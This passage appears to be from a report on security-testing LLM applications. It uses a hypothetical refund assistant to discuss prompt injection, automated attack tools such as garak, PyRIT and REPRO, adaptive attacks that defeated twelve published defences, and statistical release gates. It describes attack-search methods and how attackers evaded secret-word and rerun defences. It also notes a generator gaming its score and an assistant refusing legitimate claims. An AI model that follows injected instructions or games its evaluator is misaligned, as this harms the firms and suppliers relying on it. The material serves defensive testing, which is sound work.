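| Vulnerability database | Gives each flaw a number and a severity score | Shared catalogues of attacks and AI flaws | A weakness may affect many models, each to a different degree |
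| Patch | Replaces the faulty code | Retraining, new instructions or changes to the surrounding software | Retraining can change other behaviour and leave similar attacks working |

Static analysis only partly carries over to AI systems. An analyser for ordinary code maps the paths a program can take and searches them for forbidden patterns, such as text from a web form that ends up in a database command. Nobody has a comparable map of a language model, but developers can still scan the code a model writes. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes Meta's CodeShield, which does this partly to catch malicious code that results from prompt injection. If the refund assistant wrote small programs to search the accounts, such a scanner might spot a dangerous command but not an undeserved refund, because the code for a deserved refund looks the same.

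Vulnerability databases work well when a flaw belongs to particular versions of a product. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is listed in the main database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), as CVE-2025-32711, where anyone can learn that Microsoft has fixed it. The general tendency of language models to follow instructions in an email is harder to register, because it has no affected version and no fixed one. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to submit attacks on machine learning to a system like CVE, but they did not know how to score their severity.

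Patches raise a similar difficulty. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse too. Microsoft took it offline, which few firms could do with a system their business depends on. A developer who repairs ordinary code can usually see which lines have changed, but one who retrains a model gets a new set of numbers and has to test whether the model still does its job and whether the old attack still works. Kumar and colleagues doubted that such a test would be conclusive, because attacks often carry over from one model to another.

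### How developers got SQL injection under control

SQL injection is the most encouraging precedent for fixing a security flaw with better tools. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor can type a name followed by a command of their own, and the database will run both, which can give a stranger access to the entire database.

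Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. Because the two are separate, the database treats anything in the slot as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command. Repeated attempts don't weaken this protection.

The remedy for SQL injection spread slowly. Hackers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before better defaults and methods made the flaw rare. Tools can help because safe and unsafe code look different. An analyser can flag a line that pastes text into a command, and a programming library can make the safe form the easiest one to use.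 A developer who has never heard of SQL injection may avoid it by following the library's examples.

### Why prompt injection may not have such a fix

David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. He published his comparison in December 2025 because he had noticed experienced web security staff mistaking prompt injection for another version of SQL injection. He considers this dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix.

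A database treats commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from a single stream of text. Developers can mark outside text as data, try to detect attacks, or train a model to prioritize its instructions. David C regards all these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not make.

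He argues this but does not prove it, and writes only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete remedy. Newer models resist such attacks better, but a low failure rate does not protect a system the way a parameterised query does, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

David C suggests that developers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with more rights than the person who tricks it into using them. For example, a conventional payment program might have access to every supplier's account and refund any order listed in a request. A supplier could list a competitor's order and collect the money. The developer can fix this by making the program check that the order belongs to the supplier who requested the refund.

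The same check is hard to build into the refund assistant's model. A clerk told the assistant to work through the inbox, but the request for money came from an email, which may claim to pass on an order from the clerk's manager. The model has to infer from the text who it is acting for, and the attacker writes part of that text. A developer can fix a conventional program by adding the missing check, but the model can still mistake who it is acting for, however well the developer writes its instructions.

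A firm should therefore judge an assistant by its permissions. If an attacker might control what the model does, the worst case is the harm they could do with direct access to its tools. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a supplier's email could do only what the supplier may do, such as ask for a refund. Ordinary code or a clerk would have to approve the payment. More elaborate designs use the software around the model to keep instructions separate from untrusted text.

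The argument also limits what a security vendor can honestly promise. David C warns buyers about products sold as able to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists several available filters, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Llama Guard 3. It also cites tests in which single defences proved brittle and attackers did better by combining methods. The security foundation OWASP, which ranks prompt injection as the leading risk for language-model applications, therefore recommends several layers of defence.

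Filters and monitoring can still help. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so logging failed tool calls can help developers spot one in preparation. But some risk will remain, and David C writes that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

### Why firms would adopt the tools

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that companies tend to protect themselves once they have encountered a threat or expect to become a target. A firm that has never noticed an attack on its assistant may therefore need an outside reason to buy tools or run tests.

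Customers can give developers a reason to test their systems. If 64% of organisations now assess AI tools before deployment, as the World Economic Forum reports, a company that sells refund assistants will have to answer its customers' questions, and test results help it do so. Liability for damage can also give developers a reason to test. A firm whose assistant leaks suppliers' bank details may face claims for compensation, and an insurer that covers such losses has a reason to ask how the firm tests its system. At least one company, the AI Underwriting Company, already combines insurance for AI risks with standards.

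Customers can use standards instead of each inventing their own questions. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223. David C's advice, which he aligns with these requirements, is to train developers and risk owners, design the system on the assumption that the model is confusable, make attacks harder, and monitor what happens. A standard doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract.

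The EU's AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a malicious email to an agent seems to fit the description.

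"High-risk" covers certain sensitive uses and AI in some regulated products. The refund assistant would probably fall outside it, but a system that ranks job applicants would not. David C illustrates prompt injection with such a system, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it.

The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed sensitive uses. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the duty only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm could therefore launch an applicant-ranking system in November 2027 and stay outside the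 duty by leaving its design alone, even as attackers improve their methods.

The amended Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues met a customer who expected its provider to deliver something robust. The maker of a high-risk system will have to put such expectations into a contract.

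Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act doesn't specify how robust a system must be. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the thoroughness of robustness tests among the points that must be judged in context. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., identifies shortcomings in the provisions and calls for legal terms and machine learning research to match more closely. The Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A tool's report will help a firm document its tests, but it can't establish that they were adequate.

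The amendment also lets a high-risk system meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Firms can then use one security process for both laws. Whether that process adequately covers attacks on models will depend on how companies and authorities apply it.

### Safety as a product

*The case for AGI safety products* argues that selling protection to firms can also help with the dangers of much more powerful AI. Its author works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, and published the post alongside Apollo's announcement that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Apollo was also developing products to monitor and control coding agents, so the author had an interest in the conclusion.

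The argument rests on an overlap between what customers want now and what safety will require later. Stricter access controls help firms keep attackers from misusing their agents, and the same controls would limit a future model that pursued aims of its own. Paying customers also provide data from real deployments, which a research group would find hard to obtain. Investors can fund large automated tests faster than charities can. The argument includes a comparison with solar power, which moved from university laboratories to large manufacturers once the main obstacle was no longer scientific.

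The case for ordinary security tools is simpler because it doesn't depend on a forecast about future AI. A research paper that describes an attack doesn't protect the refund assistant until somebody turns the attack into a test the firm's developers can run, and keeps that test up to date. Companies with customers have a reason to do this dull work.

Companies that sell these tools also have a reason to do whatever pays best. The post warns of "getting pulled sideways". A company may start by selling safety tests to AI developers, learn that they will pay more for tests of what their models can do, and gradually shift to selling those. At each step, someone can argue that the extra income will eventually benefit safety. The author admits to worrying personally about such motivated reasoning, and adds that nobody has yet verified in practice that even monitoring, the most promising product,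 works out as hoped.

A more immediate problem is that buyers can't easily tell a good tool from a bad one. Suppose one vendor hires skilled attackers who know how its filter works, and reports that 10% of their attempts got through. A competitor tests its filter on the same public list of old attacks it used for training, and reports 0.1%. The competitor's product may well be worse, even though its reported rate is a hundred times lower. Vendors can therefore lose sales by testing honestly, unless customers ask who carried out the attacks and what the attackers knew about the defence.

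A useful tool can also lead a firm to take more risk. If a filter stops nine out of ten successful attacks, the firm's expected loss falls by 90%. If the firm then feels safe enough to raise the assistant's refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, and attackers claim the maximum each time, the expected loss returns to its original level.

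## Programs that search for attacks

A developer who tests the refund assistant with a stored list of malicious emails learns only how it handles those emails. An automated attack tool can write new ones and revise them based on how the assistant responds. Both developers and attackers can download several such tools for free.

### How the attack loop works

Suppose the developer wants to know whether an email can make the assistant pay a refund that the firm doesn't owe. The developer connects the tool to a copy of the assistant with invented accounts, describes the forbidden outcome and limits the number of attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide what happens next into four steps, which the tool repeats:

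1. **Propose.** A generator, usually another language model, writes a batch of emails.
2. **Score.** The assistant processes each email, and a judge rates the result. The judge can be a program that checks the accounts for a refund, or a language model that reads the assistant's reply.
3. **Select.** The tool keeps the emails that scored best.
4. **Update.** The tool adjusts its search. It might show the generator the best emails along with the assistant's responses, so that the next batch builds on them.

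The loop ends when an email succeeds or the attempts run out. The developer gets the successful email and a record of what the assistant did with it.

The score has to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If the judge checks only whether the assistant sent the refund, all failed emails get the same score and the tool can only guess until one works. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and also showed the generator the target's responses. An email that got the assistant to prepare a refund but not send it would score higher than one the assistant ignored.

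If the firm has put a filter in front of the assistant, the developer should leave the filter on during the test. Emails that the filter blocks then score badly, so the search moves towards emails that get past it. A general-purpose tool can therefore produce an adaptive attack on a defence that the tool's makers had never heard of.

### Four ways to search

The methods differ mainly in how the tool finds its next proposal, which determines how much access to the model it requires.

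**Gradients.** Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate which change to the input would raise the loss fastest, as in the attacks on image classifiers. This works less well for text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. One well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for language models. A firm that rents its model can't use them directly because the provider keeps the parameters secret.

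Some methods need only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes one that makes random changes to the end of a prompt and keeps those that make a compliant answer more probable. It takes up to 10,000 queries for each forbidden behaviour, and most commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

**Reinforcement learning.** Training adjusts the generator's own parameters so that it produces more of the attacks that scored well. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The method can work from the target's answers alone, though several of their scoring formulas also used the target's probabilities. The tester has to pay for training the generator as well as for the queries.

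**Genetic search** keeps a pool of attacks and uses a language model to write variations on the best ones. It requires only the target's answers. To stop the pool from filling with near copies, Nasr and colleagues grouped attacks by length and diversity and kept the best in each group. They allowed 800 queries per test case, and successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

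People can attack an assistant with only a text box. They work slowly and expect to be paid, but they can understand what the assistant is for and invent a plausible pretext. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people through an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### Tools a developer can run today

Developers can do most searches for attacks with four open-source tools. Three are for language models, and the fourth, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is mainly for classifiers and similar models.

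| Tool | Who maintains it | What goes in | What comes out | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and volunteers | A connection to a model or chat system, and a choice of probes | Pass and fail rates for each probe, with logs | A catalogue, partly fixed and partly adaptive |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | A connection to the system, a goal and a way to score answers | Recorded conversations with scores | Fixed prompts or adaptive conversations |
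| promptfoo | OpenAI | A description of the application and a choice of tests | A report of failed tests | Written for the application, some of them adaptive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | A Linux Foundation project begun by IBM | A trained model and sample data | Altered inputs and the model's results on them | Computed for the particular model |

NVIDIA's *garak* is the closest to a conventional security scanner. The garak project compares it to nmap, a program that searches networks for weak points. Each garak probe sends a family of attacks, such as known jailbreaks or instructions in an unusual encoding, and a detector checks the model's answers. InfosecTrain's *Automated LLM Pentesting using Garak* describes the output, which includes a full report and a separate log of successful attacks. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, a 2026 version also estimates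 how much chance could have affected each success rate.

Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* is a toolkit for people who can program. Its components, according to AppSec Santa, include converters that disguise prompts, scorers that rate the answers, and a memory that stores the results. A tester can send a fixed list of prompts or have an attacking model hold a conversation with the target. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment that covers attacks on agents, such as tool misuse and memory poisoning.

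Microsoft (2025) has also built PyRIT into a testing service on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, SecurityWeek quoted the company's warning that the tool "is not a replacement for manual red teaming". Microsoft meant PyRIT to do the tedious work and show experts where to look.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported on 9 March that OpenAI planned to buy Promptfoo, and Promptfoo's code page now describes it as part of OpenAI. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents. The code remains free to use and modify. The investor research firm Sacra reports that the free version limits the number of attack probes, and that the tool also works with models from Anthropic, Google and others.

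A firm that compares models with promptfoo is using a tool owned by one of the competing model developers. The code is open, so outsiders can check it for bias, but they have to repeat the check each time the code changes.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox would be useful if the firm trained a classifier to check photographs of damaged pallets. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats it covers: altered inputs, poisoned training data, model theft and attacks on the privacy of training data. IBM has donated the project to the Linux Foundation, and it is still under development. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* describes a version that added support for recent object detection models and dropped two outdated software frameworks.

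### What REPRO found in 24 queries

Alotaibi and Ahmed's tool, REPRO, searches for jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. It generates prompts using a compressed language model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. REPRO starts with 24 prompts for each forbidden behaviour. After each round it keeps the best three and writes 21 new ones, choosing among 58 techniques according to how well each has worked before. It can also combine two partly successful prompts.

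The researchers report that REPRO succeeded on every behaviour they tried against all 36 models. They kept detailed query records for 211 behaviours across five of the models. The median was 24 queries, the mean was 161, and the hardest case took 5,589. The opening batch was also 24 queries, so the tool found a working prompt for more than half of these behaviours before revising anything.

That opening batch often included prompts from attacks that had already worked on other behaviours, up to eight of the 24. The list of techniques also grew from one model to the next. Reusing earlier successes saves queries, but the search also worked without them. In a separate experiment, the researchers switched off the store of old attacks, reset what the tool had learned about its techniques, and limited it to 100 rounds. It still succeeded on all 50 behaviours against GPT-4o mini and on 49 of 50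 against Llama 3.3 70B.

Other test conditions matter more to a firm:

- The researchers attacked models through their ordinary interfaces, without the extra filters that a product may have.
- The 36 models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, but none as recent as Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
- REPRO tests single-message jailbreaks. It doesn't test instructions hidden in a supplier's email.
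- The researchers copied the results of competing methods from earlier papers, which used other judges and numbers of queries, so the comparison can't show which method is best.

### When the judge is wrong

REPRO stops working on a behaviour as soon as its judge, the language model Qwen3-8B, classifies an answer as harmful, and the same verdict counts towards the success rate. If the judge wrongly classifies a harmless answer as harmful, the tool records a success and never returns to that behaviour.

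Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false successes this way. Suppose a target refuses every request, and the judge mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attacks gives a 21% chance of at least one false success after 24 attempts and an 80% chance after 161. A longer search therefore produces more false successes as well as more real ones.

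Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their judge, Qwen, by having two other language models judge 365 stored answers. All three judges agreed on 80% of the answers, but on only 61% of those from one recent Grok model. The researchers write that Qwen was stricter than GPT-4, so a different judge would have raised their success rate. The counts in their paper suggest the opposite, because as labelled they show that Qwen accepted 237 answers as successful attacks and GPT-4 accepted 189. GPT-4 rejected 54 answers that Qwen accepted, and Qwen rejected six that GPT-4 accepted. The researchers had also aimed for a sample in which about 70% of answers were successes, which fits the counts as labelled but would not fit them with the labels reversed.

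If the labels are right, GPT-4 would have rejected 23% of the successes in this sample. GPT-4 can be wrong too, and the researchers found no false successes when they checked accepted answers against two benchmarks' published instructions for judges. But their figure of 100% is correct only if every success is real, and they call for a check by a judge not used in the search.

A generator can also learn to exploit the score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attack was supposed to make a model output a chosen phrase despite a defence. The generator could choose both the phrase and the prompt. It wrote a prompt that repeated a meaningless string 50 times, which made the model likely to repeat it once more. This earned a high score without testing the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked their reported attacks by hand. In their contest, a program decided whether each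 attack had worked, and people settled appeals when it was wrong.

For the refund assistant, the developer can avoid much of this trouble by having a program check the test accounts for an undeserved payment. A language model can still rate near misses during the search, because its errors there waste attempts but don't produce false successes. When the forbidden outcome is harder to define, such as giving a supplier misleading advice, someone has to read the successful attacks before the team acts on them.

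### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Nasr and colleagues used their four methods to test 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and the 2026 USENIX Security conference included their paper in its programme.

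Most of the prompt injection defences were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent does tasks with email, calendars and other tools. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the genetic search. The first two columns of results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
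|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

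The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who relied on that attack would have concluded that the undefended agent was safe, although the search succeeded in three-quarters of cases.

Defences that retrain the model did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, failed 2% of the time under fixed attacks and 96% under the search. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, which also trains a model to resist injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues argue that, as with image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. Adversarial training held up better because it searched for new attacks throughout.

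Two of the 12 defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and flags an injection if the model doesn't repeat it. The generator learned to write text that let the model repeat the word and still changed its task. MELON's second run uses a hidden request to summarise the same material. Without a description of this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time against an agent on Llama 3.3 70B. When the generator was given one, it wrote instructions that applied only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

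A stranger who emails a firm wouldn't have all these advantages. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which a real product would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues justify this with an 1883 principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Their results therefore show whether a defence can withstand a well-informed attacker, and probably overstate how often a casual one would succeed.

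The fixed attack also had a single template, whereas the search had up to 800 attempts, so the difference in results reflects the number of attempts as well as their quality. The comparison is still fair, because real attackers can persist too. The researchers left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, their attack would have been certain to fail against such designs, though these suit fewer tasks.

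Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with other tests. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defences they examined, with success rates above 50%.

### People still find what programs miss

The contest gave participants 40 challenges, some with defences and some without. Nobody told them which defences were in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. They beat every challenge. A prize for the shortest successful attack on each one encouraged them to keep improving attacks that already worked.

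Nasr and colleagues compared people with the genetic search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. But up to 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once on each and might have done better with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program, so a firm that hires one tester at random probably won't match the crowd's results.

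Averages from the contest can also mislead. With PromptGuard switched on, 23.8% of the attacks sent to one Gemini model worked, and 9.3% worked without it, but the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. People of different skill made different numbers of attempts, and they may have reused what they learned in one challenge on the next. For a firm that wants to know whether an attack exists, a single success matters more than the average.

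### One message or fifteen

Most tools let a tester limit how long an attack may continue, and this limit can completely change the result. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each response and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as new. Suppliers who can repeatedly email the refund assistant and read its replies are in much the same position as the attacker.

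Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first message was counted, and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. Some of this increase would have occurred even if the attacker had learned nothing, because 15 independent attempts at a 1% success rate give a 14% chance of at least one success. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against testing with a single message, but weaker evidence that the attackers' adjustments caused the increase.

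Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A developer can apply this with little extra effort by running the same tool with a second or third attacking model.

The overall scores also hid large differences between targets. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 8.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, which the researchers treat as no real difference, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. These two figures are rough because the published transcripts work out to about 15 attacks per model in each scenario, but the researchers' confidence intervals for them don't overlap. A firm that chooses a model by its average score could pick the one most vulnerable to attack in the firm's own task.

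### How to read a clean scan

If a tool finds nothing, the developer knows that the tool failed to break this version of the system within the allowed attempts, as far as the judge could tell. With a fixed list, that mostly rules out old attacks in their original wording. This is useful because criminals reuse what they find online, but GPT-5 Mini's perfect result against the fixed attack shows that such a result may be weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

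An adaptive search that finds nothing is better evidence of robustness, but not proof. Nasr and colleagues could compare the search with human attackers in 29 scenarios. The search found no successful attack in about nine of them, and people found one in every one of those.

More thorough testing gives better evidence but costs more. A firm that lists 20 things the refund assistant must never do, and allows 800 attempts at each, has to pay for up to 16,000 runs of the assistant, plus the generator and the judge. It also has to test the complete assistant, because a scan of the rented model alone would miss a refund tool that accepts any bank account, and might report harmful text that the assistant's other safeguards would stop.

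A successful attack is far more informative than a scan that finds nothing, because one confirmed example proves that the assistant can fail in that way. The developer can see which email caused the payment and which check was missing. The firm can then have its human testers focus on the outcomes that would harm it most and that the program failed to produce.

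## Tests that can stop a release

If developers fix a fault in the refund assistant but discard the malicious email that exposed it, a later change can bring the fault back without anyone noticing. To catch this, a release gate replays stored attacks against each new version and stops the release if too many succeed.

### From a successful attack to a stored test

Suppose an automated search has found an email containing the false claim that a clerk approved a refund last week. The assistant relies on this claim and recommends the refund to the clerk on duty. The developers first triage the finding, which means checking that it is real and deciding how much it matters. They send the email 20 more times, resetting the test accounts each time, and the assistant recommends the refund in 10 of those runs. They rate the fault as moderate because a clerk still has to approve the payment.

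The developers then cut the email down to the sentences the attack needs, deleting one sentence at a time and testing what remains. This is slower than in ordinary software because the outputs are random. An email that works half the time fails five times in a row only 3% of the time, so after five failures the developers can be fairly sure that the last sentence they deleted was necessary. If the email works only one time in ten, it fails five times in a row 59% of the time, so they need about 30 failures in a row.

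Finally, they store the email with everything they need to repeat the test: the test accounts, the model version and its settings, the assistant's instructions and tools, and the forbidden outcome. A program should be able to check for that outcome. Here it could look for a refund, or a recommended refund, on a charge that the supplier paid only once. Comparing the assistant's reply with an earlier one would be useless, because the wording differs from run to run. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends checking whether the new version breaks a constraint that the old one kept. To test for leaks, Zhou suggests planting invented names and record numbers in the test data, so that a program can flag any reply that wrongly includes one.

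Zhou would replay the stored cases whenever a team changes the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents. A change to an agent's tools is an equally good reason to replay them. Because a provider can update a rented model without notice, the firm should also run the tests on a schedule. Alotaibi and Ahmed propose using the attacks that their search tool saves as a test set of this kind, but they did not try this in a working build pipeline.

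### One change goes through the gate

Consider again the developer who rewrites the assistant's instructions so that it can approve claims of up to 200 euros without asking a clerk. On the current version, the stored attacks and their variants produce an undeserved recommendation in 2% of attempts, and clerks catch most of them. The firm's gate might look like this:

| When | Attacks | Legitimate tasks | If the version fails |
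|---|---|---|---|
| At each commit | 100 runs of the most serious stored cases | 20 routine claims | The developer can't merge the change |
| Each night | 600 runs of stored attacks and new variants, plus a search for new attacks | 200 claims, some of them unusual | The team can't release until it has dealt with the result |
| Before a new model or wider powers | All of the above, a longer search and human attackers | All stored claims | A named manager decides |

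The commit check stops the change within minutes, because four of the 100 attacks end in an undeserved payment. The change has removed the clerk who used to catch the model's mistakes, so a fault the developers had rated as moderate now costs money, even if the model is no easier to deceive than before. The next commit passes after the developers add a few lines of ordinary code, which release a refund for a double charge only if the accounts show two payments and send all other claims to a clerk.

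Overnight, the larger test shows that undeserved recommendations have risen from 2% to 5%. The new instructions tell the assistant to settle claims quickly, and it now checks the ones it passes to the clerk less carefully. The developer adds a warning to distrust any email that mentions an earlier approval. The attacks now fail, but so do a third of the legitimate claims, because honest suppliers also mention earlier approvals. If the gate contained only attacks, this version would have passed, as would an assistant that refused everything. The gate therefore also includes legitimate tasks, and those that resemble attacks are the most useful.

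The gate in this example allows no undeserved payments, but compares undeserved recommendations with their previous rate. A limit of zero is only practical if something other than the model's judgement makes the outcome nearly impossible. If attacks had a true success rate of 0.2%, a nightly run of 600 would include at least one success on 70% of nights, and the gate would block most releases even though the rate had not changed.

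Zhou also suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider or a wider purpose would call for the full set of tests and new attacks by people, while a small edit to a prompt might need only part of the set. But a short edit can be a large change. The 200-euro rule is only one sentence, but it lets the assistant spend money.

### How many attempts a test needs

Running each stored attack once is rarely enough. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, the verdict varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. It varied for 5–12% even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Larsen attributes this remaining variation partly to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and partly to mistakes by the language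 model that judged the answers. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at the least random setting and 90.3% at the most random.

The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the requests used no tricks to get past a refusal, so the percentages may not hold for a large commercial agent under attack. The practical lesson is to test at the settings the product uses. A majority verdict is also the wrong standard for a security test, because if the assistant resists an email nine times in ten, the supplier can send it again.

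When every attempt fails, the developers can still work out how high the true attack success rate might be. If the rate is p, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that n independent attempts all fail. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1%, so a persistent attacker could still succeed. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts with no successes.

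Comparing two versions takes more work, because chance affects both results. Let p₁ be the old success rate and p₂ the new one. The number of attempts required on each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{false alarm}} + z_{\text{miss}})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two z values set how often the test may be wrong. The first is 1.96 for a test that checks for a change in either direction with 5% false alarms. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real change of this size four times in five. With rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives about 585 attempts per version. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a set of methods for testing agents, uses a one-sided formula that checks only for deterioration. This lowers the first value to 1.645 and the number of attempts to about 461. It suits a gate because there is no reason to stop a version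 that got better. With only 100 attempts per version, the one-sided test would miss the rise from 2% to 5% about two times in three.

A gate needs a third verdict, inconclusive, besides pass and fail. Bhardwaj describes an agent that must complete a task at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. A 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200. A team can respond to an inconclusive result by running more attempts or asking a person to review it.

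Developers can often stop testing earlier if they check the results after each attempt. Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s, to do this. Suppose the gate should pass a version with a 2% attack success rate and stop one with 5%, with the same error rates as before. The score starts at zero. Each failed attack subtracts one point and each successful attack adds 29.5, because a success is much stronger evidence for 5% than a failure is for 2%. The version passes once the score drops below −50 and fails once it rises above 89. It therefore passes after 51 attacks if it withstands them all, and fails after four if they all succeed. The test takes between 100 and 150 attempts on average, while a test with a fixed number needs about 190. Both figures are lower than 461 because the version is compared with a fixed limit of 2%, so developers don't also have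 to estimate an older version's rate.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, checking the results after each run cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. But the agents passed every run, and an agent that never fails always reaches the passing score after the same number of runs. The experiments therefore show how many runs the method needs when nothing is wrong, but not whether it catches a version that has got worse. Bhardwaj had not yet tested it on deliberately damaged agents, and none of the experiments involved an attacker.

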